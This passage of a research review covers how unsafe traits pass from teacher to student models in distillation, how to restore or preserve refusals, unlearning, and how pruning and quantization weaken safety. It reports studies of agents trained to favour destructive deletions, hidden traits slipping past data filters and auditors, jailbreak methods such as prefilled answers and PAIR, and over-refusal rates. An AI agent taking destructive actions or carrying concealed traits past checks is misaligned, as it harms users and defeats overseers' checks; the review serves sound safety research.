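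The figures are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. With 100 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the least safe Qwen student is about 50% to 69%. That alone would put its ratio between about 0.50 and 0.72. The most weakened Llama teacher also gave broken answers to 19% of the harmful requests, which makes its ratio harder to interpret. König and colleagues consider the 0.25 in the row above more reliable.

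It is also unclear how hidden the transfer was. König and colleagues filtered out repetitive or broken answers, but a teacher that refuses less may write harmless answers differently, perhaps with fewer warnings or a more eager opening. A student could learn that style and become less likely to refuse. The study had no control teacher altered in a way unrelated to refusal, so part of the effect may come from learning from a damaged model.

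### Agents that learn to delete things

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether an agent's dangerous behaviors can pass through filtered data. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer deleting things, then had it plan harmless tasks such as recording the results of a test. They filtered out every plan containing words such as "delete" or "purge", then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

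The researchers gave this student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account with unusual login activity, which the student could archive, suspend, flag for review or delete. Its first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of that increase came from the short form of the teacher's plans rather than from deletion. Those plans had about 9 to 14 words and usually one action, while the original model's had about 65 words and three or four actions. A student that learns to choose one action immediately will sometimes choose a destructive one. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on plans in the same short form but with reversible actions. Its student, the format-matched control, chose a destructive first action 6.9% of the time. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks did so 16.4% of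 the time.

The controls looked safer in a second test, where the agents could investigate over several turns and their actions actually ran.

| Model | First action was destructive | Episode ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

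The share of episodes that ended in destruction was 22.7 percentage points higher for the deleting teacher's student than for the format-matched control, which is the fairest comparison. Students acted destructively mainly when the instructions left the choice open. When a task made clear that something was protected, for instance because of a lawsuit, they did so 0% to 3% of the time in nearly every test.

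Dang and colleagues have revised their paper since the first version in April 2026, and most of the effects are much smaller in the revision. The first version used 20 ambiguous tasks. The revised version uses 100 and reports 500 trials for each of three training runs. The table shows how often the student's first action was destructive, with the untrained student's rate in brackets.

| Teacher and student | First version | Revised version | Revised version's three runs |
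|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 100% (5%) | 35.5% (1.2%) | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 100% (5%) | 16.6% (3.6%) | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 100% (20%) | 25.5% (16.2%) | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 35% (0%) | 10.7% (3.6%) | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 10% (0%) | 16.0% (1.2%) | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |

The spread between runs matters as much as the averages. The same recipe produced one student that acted destructively 8.8% of the time and another that did so 59.8% of the time. A developer who trained and tested only one student could easily conclude that the teacher's habit was harmless, or that it passed on almost completely. The result for Qwen is especially uncertain because one of its three runs ended well below Qwen's original rate.

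The results also depend on which actions the agent can choose from. With only one harmless alternative to deletion, the original model chose a destructive action 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%, so the training made little difference. The gap was much larger when the agent had the full set of alternatives. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often a real agent would delete something important.

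### Why filters can miss the fault

Dang and colleagues had another language model read the filtered plans and flag anything that hinted at deletion. The model removed one plan out of 1,200. Students trained on the remaining plans were no safer on average, and their first action was destructive 41.8% of the time. Removing that plan raised one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, which shows how much chance can affect results with training sets this small.

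The filtering itself may have passed on part of the habit. The filter discarded 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers' plans, and for many tasks no plan survived. The surviving mix of tasks could therefore reflect the teacher's preference even though every plan looked harmless on its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter removed few of the larger models' plans and those models still passed on the habit.

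Draganov and colleagues gave their filters far more help than a real developer would have. They told one filtering model exactly which preference the data carried and how it got there, but student models still acquired the preference. None of the 11 defences the team applied to the data consistently stopped the transfer.

Rewording the data has had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier work in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Draganov and colleagues had another model rewrite every answer, which usually weakened the preference without removing it. Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the prompts instead, and many students still acquired the trait. Paraphrasing may help, but developers can't assume it removes the teacher's faults from the data.

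### Searching the data for the teacher's instructions

A more promising check looks at the whole dataset at once. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the idea that if hidden instructions gave the teacher its trait, those instructions should predict the data better than any others. Their method, SALVE, searches for the instructions $s$ that minimize

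$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the teacher's answer, $n$ is the number of examples and $p$ is the original model's probability. Trying every possible sentence would take too long. SALVE first finds a set of numbers that works in place of written instructions, then asks the model to put them into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

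Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered instructions named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven common methods that did not have the model put the numbers into words never identified the right animal.

SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had not changed the student's behavior. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the student, some models that had seemed resistant acquired preferences. Ministral's apparent resistance may therefore depend on the training method, and a dataset that had no effect on one student could still affect another.

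The method works best on faults that fit into a few sentences of instructions. A fault that came from training, such as a slight tendency to delete files in unclear situations, may be harder to put into words. The method also needs access to a model's weights, though not always the teacher's. Hu and colleagues recovered traits such as flattery and misalignment from real data about which answers people prefer, after a different model had selected examples that favored those traits.

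Developers can also question the finished student. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models with a planted preference. In tests that asked these models directly about their preferences, a judge detected a problem every time, but it also raised a false alarm in 30% of the tests on a clean model. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the models with the planted preference from the clean one. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after certain words in the prompt. Auditors are therefore most useful when they already have some idea of the fault.

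### Keeping the student close to its original self

Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to prevent the transfer during training. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty when the student's token probabilities move away from those of the model it started as:

$$L(t) = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability, $p$ is the student's, and $\lambda(t)$ is the strength of the penalty at time $t$. The strength stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0. The penalty resembles the methods that Alssum and colleagues used to preserve refusals, but it is meant to keep the student from picking up a new trait.

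In one set of experiments, teachers with a favorite animal wrote out solutions to grade-school math problems. The probability that a student would name that animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models after ordinary training, and by 0.9 after liminal training. The students' math scores improved almost as much with liminal training, by an average of 22.2 points instead of 23.0. However, Gemma's probability of naming the animal still rose by 4.1 points with liminal training, and Llama's math score improved by 7.3 points less than with ordinary training.

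Liminal training worked especially well in a test where the teacher solved math problems in French. After ordinary training, the student answered about 75% of unrelated English questions in French. After liminal training, it did so 5.5% of the time, the same rate as before training. Its math score still rose from 29.3% to 51.8%, compared with 59.1% after ordinary training. Answers in French are easy to notice, so the test shows how well the method separates a skill from a style, not whether it can find a hidden fault.

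A penalty applied only during the last pass was much less effective, because the student had already picked up the trait. Stopping the training early didn't prevent transfer either. Freezing the model's early layers helped only partly and increasingly hurt math performance.

The main weakness of liminal training is that nobody has shown it stops a dangerous trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested preferences and language because they couldn't pass on misalignment reliably enough to study it. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, the method only delayed the transfer. The student caught up as the penalty faded and still recognized 49% of digits, compared with 55% without the method. The penalty also can't remove a fault that the student already had.

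Using a teacher from another model family is simpler and should block most transfer through model-specific patterns. But it gives up the advantages of a teacher that shares the student's tokenizer and tendencies, and it doesn't block traits that can pass through ordinary wording.

### When nobody plants the fault

In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a fault. It was usually strong, and it affected all or most of the teacher's answers. Real teachers have weaker faults that appear in only some of their answers, and developers mix their outputs with other data. Draganov and colleagues found that transfer depended on the share of affected examples, so mixing should weaken transfer.

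Other results also suggest that a serious hidden fault will rarely pass from teacher to student by accident. König and colleagues found that Llama's students stayed safe until the teacher was answering almost every harmful request. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a certain phrase. Its students picked up no measurable destructive behavior, although the teacher had not learned it very strongly. Even deliberate attempts to pass on misalignment have sometimes failed.

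But the most important condition, a shared starting model, is now common. The specialist teachers used to train DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiMo-V2-Flash come from the same models as their students. Those students also learn from the teachers' probabilities, which is closer to the setting of the theorem than learning from sampled text. These recipes use on-policy distillation, which none of the experiments above tested, so the size of the risk is unknown.

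The most likely accidental fault is probably the loss of some refusals. Training a specialist on math or code can cause this, and the specialist may then teach a student that shares its base model. If the specialist behaved like the mildly weakened Qwen teacher, whose ASR rose from 4% to 23%, its student's ASR might rise about 6 points more than a control student's. The student might not change at all if the specialist behaved more like the Llama teacher. This is only a rough guide, since a specialist would lose its refusals in a different way from those teachers.

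Small changes in harmless preferences are much more common and can happen without a biased teacher. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that students became more or less likely to name particular animals even when trained on neutral data, especially animals the model already tended to name. A developer who finds an odd habit in a student therefore can't assume it came from the teacher. No one has surveyed ordinary distillation runs to measure how often hidden faults pass to students.

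## Passing safety to the student on purpose

A developer can teach the student safety directly instead of hoping it survives training. The student can train on a teacher's refusals or on the teacher's reasoning about why a request is harmful, or it can write its own answers for a safe teacher to score. Training on refusals is the simplest method, but it can make a student less safe.

### Copying refusals

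*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports the clearest failure. The researchers collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages, then used LoRA to fine-tune three chat models on those answers. They tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

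| Student | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The revised version of October 2026 includes repeat runs, which support some of these results more than others. Gemma's ASR averaged 19.7% over five runs, so its loss of safety is real, though the table's 16.6-point increase comes from its worst run. Qwen's ASR averaged 8.6%. Llama's increase is probably chance, because its ASR was about 12% in each of three further runs. However, its share of safe responses still fell from 77% to about 71% in those runs, because more of its answers were irrelevant or garbled.

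Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave nearly the same ASR, 19.8%. The ASR also rose in larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 4.8% to 11.6% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but only from 6.9% to 7.7% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

The researchers think that borderline refusals, which are safe but discuss the harmful subject at length, caused much of the damage. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini condemned him but mentioned the Autobahn and efforts to reduce unemployment. The Gemma student went further and listed ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including antisemitism. A judge model classified 33% of o1-mini's answers as borderline and 57% as plain refusals.

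Training only on the plain refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were initially, and roughly halved Gemma's ASR compared with training on all the answers. Removing the borderline refusals may not explain the whole difference. The smaller dataset also meant less training, and it left out about 2,700 answers that the judge classed as neither plain nor borderline refusals, some of which may have helped with a harmful request.

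Removing borderline refusals did not prevent a loss of math ability. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 70.4 to 62.6 when it trained on all the answers and to 61.5 when it trained on plain refusals. Qwen's fell from 92.1 to 87.5 and 87.7, respectively. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the loss of general ability, especially reasoning, that occurs when developers make a model safer. Over-refusal is a separate problem that neither MultiJail nor GSM8K measures.

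The test also covered Swahili and Javanese, which the training prompts did not include. Before training, Qwen gave unusable answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts. Afterward it gave fewer unusable answers but more harmful ones, so it had become more fluent without learning to refuse. Llama's ASR in the two languages fell by about 3 points. Developers therefore can't assume that refusals learned in some languages will carry over to others.

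### Copying the reasoning behind a refusal

The answers from o1-mini did not include its internal reasoning, so the students saw what it refused but often not why. Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *EASE*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, gave small students the reasons as well. The first stage works as follows:

1. The teacher receives a harmful prompt along with a written policy for that kind of request, and reasons about whether to answer.
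2. A separate safety model checks the answers, and the researchers discard any that are harmful.
3. The student trains on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, but never sees the policy. It has to learn to apply the policy without having it in the prompt.

To choose a teacher, Shi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on reasoning from each of several models and tested it on 250 jailbreak prompts. The best teacher was the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which beat R1 itself, a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and ordinary chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version was too weak, and its students did poorly even after the filter had removed its harmful answers. This fits the earlier finding that small students often learn more from a modest teacher. The result is also useful for developers because DeepSeek built the 14-billion-parameter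 model from a base model with no safety training. A model that isn't especially cautious can apparently still teach caution if it has a written policy and someone filters its answers.

A student trained this way reasons about almost every prompt, which is slow on a phone. So the researchers added a second stage to teach it when reasoning is worthwhile. They sent 10,000 disguised harmful requests to the original chat model and selected 1,500 that it had answered when it should have refused. They then trained the student to reason about those 1,500, and to respond without reasoning to 1,000 undisguised harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary tasks.

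| Training | ASR, Qwen 1.5B | ASR, Qwen 3B | ASR, Llama 3B | Tokens per answer to an ordinary question, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 42.8 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 29 |
| Direct refusals | 23.3 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 30 |
| Reasoning on every prompt | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 317 |
| EASE | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 31 |

The ASRs were measured on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and the ordinary questions come from a test of common sense. Math scores stayed within half a point of the original models' scores. The second stage raised the ASR only slightly, from 6.5% to 6.9%. Without it, answers to ordinary questions averaged 272 tokens.

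Direct refusals also made these students safer, so copying refusals doesn't always backfire. One possible reason is that the answers had already passed a safety filter. EASE's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, since some of its training prompts came from the same collection as the test. On jailbreaks gathered from online forums and other sites, the smallest EASE student had an ASR of 3.5%, while the version that reasoned about everything had 2.2%. The tests included no harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they can't show whether over-refusal increased.

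### A model as its own safety teacher

In both of these methods, the student trains on text that another model wrote. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that the mismatch between that text and what the student would write itself causes part of the safety tax. They instead use a version of the self-distillation that Cursor used for Composer 2.5, with a safety instruction as the hint. The instruction tells a fixed teacher copy of the model to refuse if the prompt is harmful, or to be helpful if it is harmless, and the student copy learns to behave that way without the instruction.

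The teacher's corrections fall mostly on the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. On 500 harmful prompts, the gap between the two copies was largest in the first 10 tokens of the answer and small after about 30. It was also large on words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". SFT weights every token of a long answer equally, so much of the training goes into words that have little to do with refusing.

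The method works only if the instruction really makes the teacher safer. Fu and colleagues measure this before training with the teacher flip rate:

$$\text{TFR}(c) = \frac{\text{harmful prompts answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{\text{all harmful prompts tested}}$$

Here $c$ is the instruction. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely, and the instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 45%. The researchers wrote 30 candidate instructions and trained each of three models separately with three of them. For every model, instructions with higher flip rates produced safer students, though three instructions per model is a small sample. The flip rate can't exceed the share of prompts that the model answers unsafely without the instruction, so it is useful for comparing instructions for one model but not for comparing models.

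The table shows averages over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, calculated from the paper's results. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| SFT on the model's own safe answers | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
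| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

The safety tax was 4.5 points with the larger model's answers, 3.5 with the model's own answers and 0.4 with self-distillation. The larger model was the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill, which is less safe than the Llama model it came from, so its result is weak evidence about outside teachers in general. Training on its answers raised the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3-8B answered from 27% to 34%.

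Self-distillation also had some bad results that the averages don't show. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused 12% of harmless prompts after self-distillation, compared with 5% after SFT on its own answers. Resistance to jailbreaks also depended on the attack. One type of attack that supplies the start of a harmful answer stopped working completely on two of the Qwen students, as one would expect if the training mainly changes the opening words. In another attack, PAIR, a model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's responses. Against PAIR, three of the five self-distilled students were less safe than the students trained with SFT on their own answers.

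A low ASR can also be misleading when testers can try many jailbreaks. Only 0.7% of attempts with human-written jailbreak templates succeeded against the self-distilled Qwen3-8B, but at least one template worked for 62% of the harmful tasks.

### Limiting what the teacher corrects

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in this kind of training. The teacher becomes less able to steer an answer back to safety as the student writes more unsafe text, so its scores late in a long answer can do more harm than good. The extra instruction also changes the teacher's style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between teacher and student, but 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety.

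Liu and colleagues' solution is to train on only about 2% of the tokens. They let the student write only as far as the teacher can still reliably steer the answer back to safety, and they extend this limit as the student becomes safer. They then train only on tokens where the teacher's choice points toward refusal, for instance where the student would write "The" but the teacher would write "But". The method also halves the work of generating answers. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, they report better safety and reasoning than with training on every token.

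Training a student mainly on the tokens most relevant to safety may also keep it from copying its teacher's over-refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a model internally to make it refuse, then used it as the teacher. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but students trained this way did not become too cautious.

Researchers haven't agreed on the best loss for this purpose. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which gives the teacher a written safety policy, uses reverse KL because the main aim is to stop the student from producing anything the policy forbids rather than to copy every acceptable answer. Liu and colleagues use forward KL, and Fu and colleagues mix the two.

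A developer whose model has lost refusals during fine-tuning can use two teachers to try to restore them without losing the new skill. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses the original chat model as the teacher for harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model as the teacher for the task it was trained on. This requires both models, which is a good reason to keep the original weights.

### Borrowing safety from a model pretrained for it

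In self-distillation, the student can learn only as much caution as an instruction can bring out of the same model. Shang and colleagues instead used a teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, that had learned caution during pretraining. Its developers had rewritten the riskier web pages in the pretraining data, rephrasing moderately unsafe ones with more context and turning the worst into conversations containing refusals or into educational articles.

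This approach, called safety pretraining, produces refusals that mostly persist through later fine-tuning. But it is expensive, and SafeLM is a weak model. Even after instruction training, it scored 26.6% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score about 25%. Shang and colleagues wanted to pass SafeLM's durable safety to a student without making the student as weak.

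Their first student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary base model of the same size. The student wrote responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM scored the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. To keep the student useful, they devoted 30% of the loss to SFT on chat and safety examples. For comparison, they trained one student on SafeLM's own text and another with an ordinary aligned model as its teacher. They also gave every model the same standard safety training, then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K's math problems to see whether its safety would last.

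| Model | ASR before math training | ASR after math training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, standard safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, ordinary aligned teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

The ASRs are averages over four sets of harmful requests, and general ability is an average over four other tests, taken before the math training. Before that training, the two students taught by SafeLM looked almost equally safe, and both looked much safer than the student that had only standard safety training and no distillation teacher. Afterward, the off-policy student was slightly less safe than that student. A developer who tested only before the math training would have had no reason to prefer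 one SafeLM student over the other, so anyone who expects others to fine-tune a model should also test it after some fine-tuning.

Durable safety seems to require both the safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy training, since neither was enough alone. Shang and colleagues found that on-policy training lowered the probability of harmful words at the points where the original student would have written them, and that off-policy training did this much less. However, the off-policy run used forward KL and the on-policy run used reverse KL, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the benefit came from training on the student's own text.

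The method also worked on larger students from another model family, but less well. After math training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama had an ASR of 11.6%, compared with 18.7% with standard safety training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%, though the distilled model was slightly less safe on one of the four test sets. The Llama students divide text into tokens differently from SafeLM, and the results depended on the method of matching their tokens to SafeLM's. When the researchers simply paired tokens by position, the smaller Llama's ASR reached 23.6%, worse than without distillation. Without the ordinary chat and safety examples, the smaller Llama became less capable, and its ASR rose by 13.5 points during math training instead of 9.9.

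The protection is weak against deliberate attempts to remove it. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the math data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the SmolLM2 students on new questions of the same kind. With 10% harmful data, the distilled student's ASR was 51.0%, compared with 57.4% for standard safety training. At 20% and above, the two were about the same. SafeLM's ASR was only 23.2% at that point, so the student lacked much of its resistance.

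In a separate experiment, SafeLM helped protect a model that handles both images and text, even though SafeLM had trained only on text. Both versions of that model began with an ASR of 0% on harmful requests. Fine-tuning on science questions raised the ASR to 8.8% with SafeLM's help and 33.3% without it.

All these results depend on a single teacher and on access to the prompts used in its safety pretraining. The largest student had 8 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher could do the same for a model with hundreds of billions.

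### Leaving a dangerous ability behind

Refusals leave a model's dangerous knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research concluding that existing unlearning methods mostly hide such knowledge, much as safety fine-tuning does. A little more fine-tuning can bring it back.

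Distillation can make the removal of a capability last, because a student doesn't always inherit abilities that its teacher retains but no longer shows. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained a copy of the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the copy learned it much faster, because its weights still held some Korean that its outputs no longer showed. A student that started from random weights and trained on the same probabilities learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

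Developers don't usually have a teacher that never learned the dangerous subject, so Lee and colleagues also tried teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One method trains the teacher to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads Korean. The student still sees Korean text, but the teacher's probabilities contain little information about the language. In the digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the teacher still knew about 3s, so its student could learn them. The students in Lee and colleagues' experiments relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers did.

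Training a student from random weights is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the noise's strength. The damage, $\alpha$, runs from 0 for an exact copy to 1 for pure noise. Distillation from the undamaged teacher then repairs the student. More damage makes the removed ability harder to recover but requires more training to restore everything else. At its strongest setting, UNDO made relearning as difficult as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, and it used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

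The method requires a student that does not already have the unwanted ability in its weights, which rules out the usual practice of fine-tuning an existing Qwen or Llama model. The teacher must also have lost that ability without losing too much else. In a test that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, the best teacher scored 80% on the operations it should keep and 1.3% on those it should lose. A teacher that scored 62% and 6.8% produced a less resistant student.

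The student also needs plenty of training data. In their most realistic test, Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma 2 2B, then repaired the damaged model with only 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining. The repaired model resisted relearning better than the model with unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods offered a similar balance of resistance and ability, so UNDO's advantage was less clear than in the small language and arithmetic experiments.

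Shang and colleagues distilled into an existing model, Zephyr-7B, instead of a student with fresh weights. Zephyr knew some hazardous biology, but the teacher had never learned it, because its developers had filtered the subject out of its pretraining data. After distillation, Zephyr scored 31.3% on a test of that knowledge, and 32.0% after further training on math. When a standard unlearning method was used, math training raised the score from 28.1% to 36.3%. But the distilled model was much worse at math before that training, scoring 17.9% on GSM8K compared with 32.5%. Math training is also a mild test of whether the knowledge can be recovered. Someone who wanted it back would train the model on biology, just as Lee and colleagues retrained their models on the abilities they had removed.

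## Pruning and quantizing the student

A trained student may still be too large for a phone or laptop, so developers often quantize it, prune it, or both. Both methods change the weights that produce the student's refusals, so a student that was safe after training needs to be tested again after compression. Quantization usually needs no teacher, but heavy pruning often does because the damaged model has to be retrained. The teacher is usually the student's own unpruned version.

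### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can store 16 different values. To quantize a group of weights, the software spaces 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest weight, then moves each weight to the nearest level. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write this as

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w - z}{s}\right) + z$$

Here, $w$ is a weight, $s$ is the gap between levels, and $z$ is the lowest level. Suppose a group contains the four weights in the table. They span 1.50, so the 16 levels are 0.10 apart. With 3 bits, there are only eight levels, about 0.21 apart.

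| Original weight | Number stored at 4 bits | Weight at 4 bits | Number stored at 3 bits | Weight at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 |
| −0.12 | 6 | −0.10 | 3 | −0.06 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 0.00 | 3 | −0.06 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.80 |

The weights change slightly at 4 bits, but at 3 bits the two middle weights become identical. One very large weight can cause the same problem at 4 bits. If the last weight were 8.00, the levels would be 0.58 apart and the two middle weights would become identical. Developers therefore quantize weights in small groups, often of 64 or 128, and store a separate $s$ and $z$ for each group.

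This simple rounding needs only the weights. Popular methods such as GPTQ and AWQ also run sample text, usually web pages, through the model and adjust the rounding to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals. They don't need another model to write or score anything.

Some methods also quantize activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text. This is harder than quantizing weights alone. When Wee and colleagues used simple rounding to reduce both weights and activations to 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7 to 118.

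### Choosing what to prune

The simplest rule for pruning individual weights is to remove those closest to zero. Wanda, a popular alternative, also considers how strongly each weight's input is active. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, give its importance score as

$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the overall size of that input across the sample text. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5. The simple rule would remove the first of these weights, and Wanda would remove the second.

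Setting weights to zero does little by itself to shrink a model or speed it up, because ordinary software still stores the zeros and multiplies by them. When von Rad and colleagues zeroed half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, the model still took up 15 gigabytes and ran only 2% faster. It ran 72% faster when they zeroed exactly two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern that some GPUs can exploit.

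In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) chose which whole layers to remove using Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. A layer that barely changes its input scores near zero and is among the first removed. None of these rules measures whether a weight or layer matters for refusals.

### How NVIDIA made Minitron

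Minitron is NVIDIA's family of pruned and distilled models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes two versions with about 4 billion parameters made from Llama 3.1 8B. The main steps were:

1. NVIDIA first trained the 8-billion-parameter model on its own data, because it didn't have Meta's. This step, called teacher correction, used about 100 billion tokens.
2. It estimated the importance of the model's parts by running sample text through it.
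3. It cut the model in two ways. The depth version kept 16 of the 32 layers. The width version kept every layer but made them narrower, for example by reducing the model's internal state from 4,096 numbers to 3,072.
4. It trained each pruned model on about 94 billion tokens to match the unpruned model's probabilities, using forward KL. The pruned models had no separate goal of predicting the actual next word.

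The teacher scored existing text instead of generating its own, so if that text contained few harmful requests, the student had few chances to learn when the teacher would refuse.

NVIDIA's first Minitron paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommended narrowing models of up to 15 billion parameters rather than removing layers. For students that had lost many layers, it recommended matching the teacher's internal states as well as its output probabilities. The Llama versions matched only the probabilities, even though one had lost half its layers.

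This kind of pruning takes less compute than training a new model, but much more than some other compression methods. The first paper reported that an 8-billion-parameter Minitron needed 40 times fewer training tokens than NVIDIA's previous model of that size. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that each Llama version took 120 to 140 hours on about 256 GPUs. Quantizing the same model with GPTQ took them 10 minutes, and pruning it with Wanda took 41 seconds.

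### The main comparison

*UniComp*, which von Rad and colleagues published in February 2026, compares all three approaches on about 40 datasets. The table shows its results for Llama 3.1 8B. BBQ is a social bias test with three answer options, so guessing would score about 33%. The misuse column gives the percentage of harmful requests the model refused, and the other columns give the percentage of the original model's score that the compressed model kept.

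| Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | BBQ score | Misuse refused | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 79 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 100 | 87 | 76 | 87 | 98 | 68 | 96 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 100 | 81 | 73 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 92 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 97 | 88 | 57 | 87 | 102 | 70 | 88 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 84 | 40 | 50 | 78 | 101 | 85 | 95 |
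| SparseGPT, half the weights | 86 | 48 | 51 | 80 | 101 | 71 | 82 |
| Minitron, depth | 92 | 47 | 44 | 36 | 86 | 69 | 62 |
| Minitron, width | 95 | 61 | 43 | 36 | 84 | 75 | 70 |

The depth-pruned Minitron kept 92% of the original's knowledge scores but only 47% of its reasoning scores, and its BBQ score fell from 79 to 44. The 4-bit AWQ version scored 76 on BBQ. A developer who looked only at knowledge scores would prefer either Minitron to the Wanda version, although both Minitrons refused fewer than half as many harmful requests as it did.

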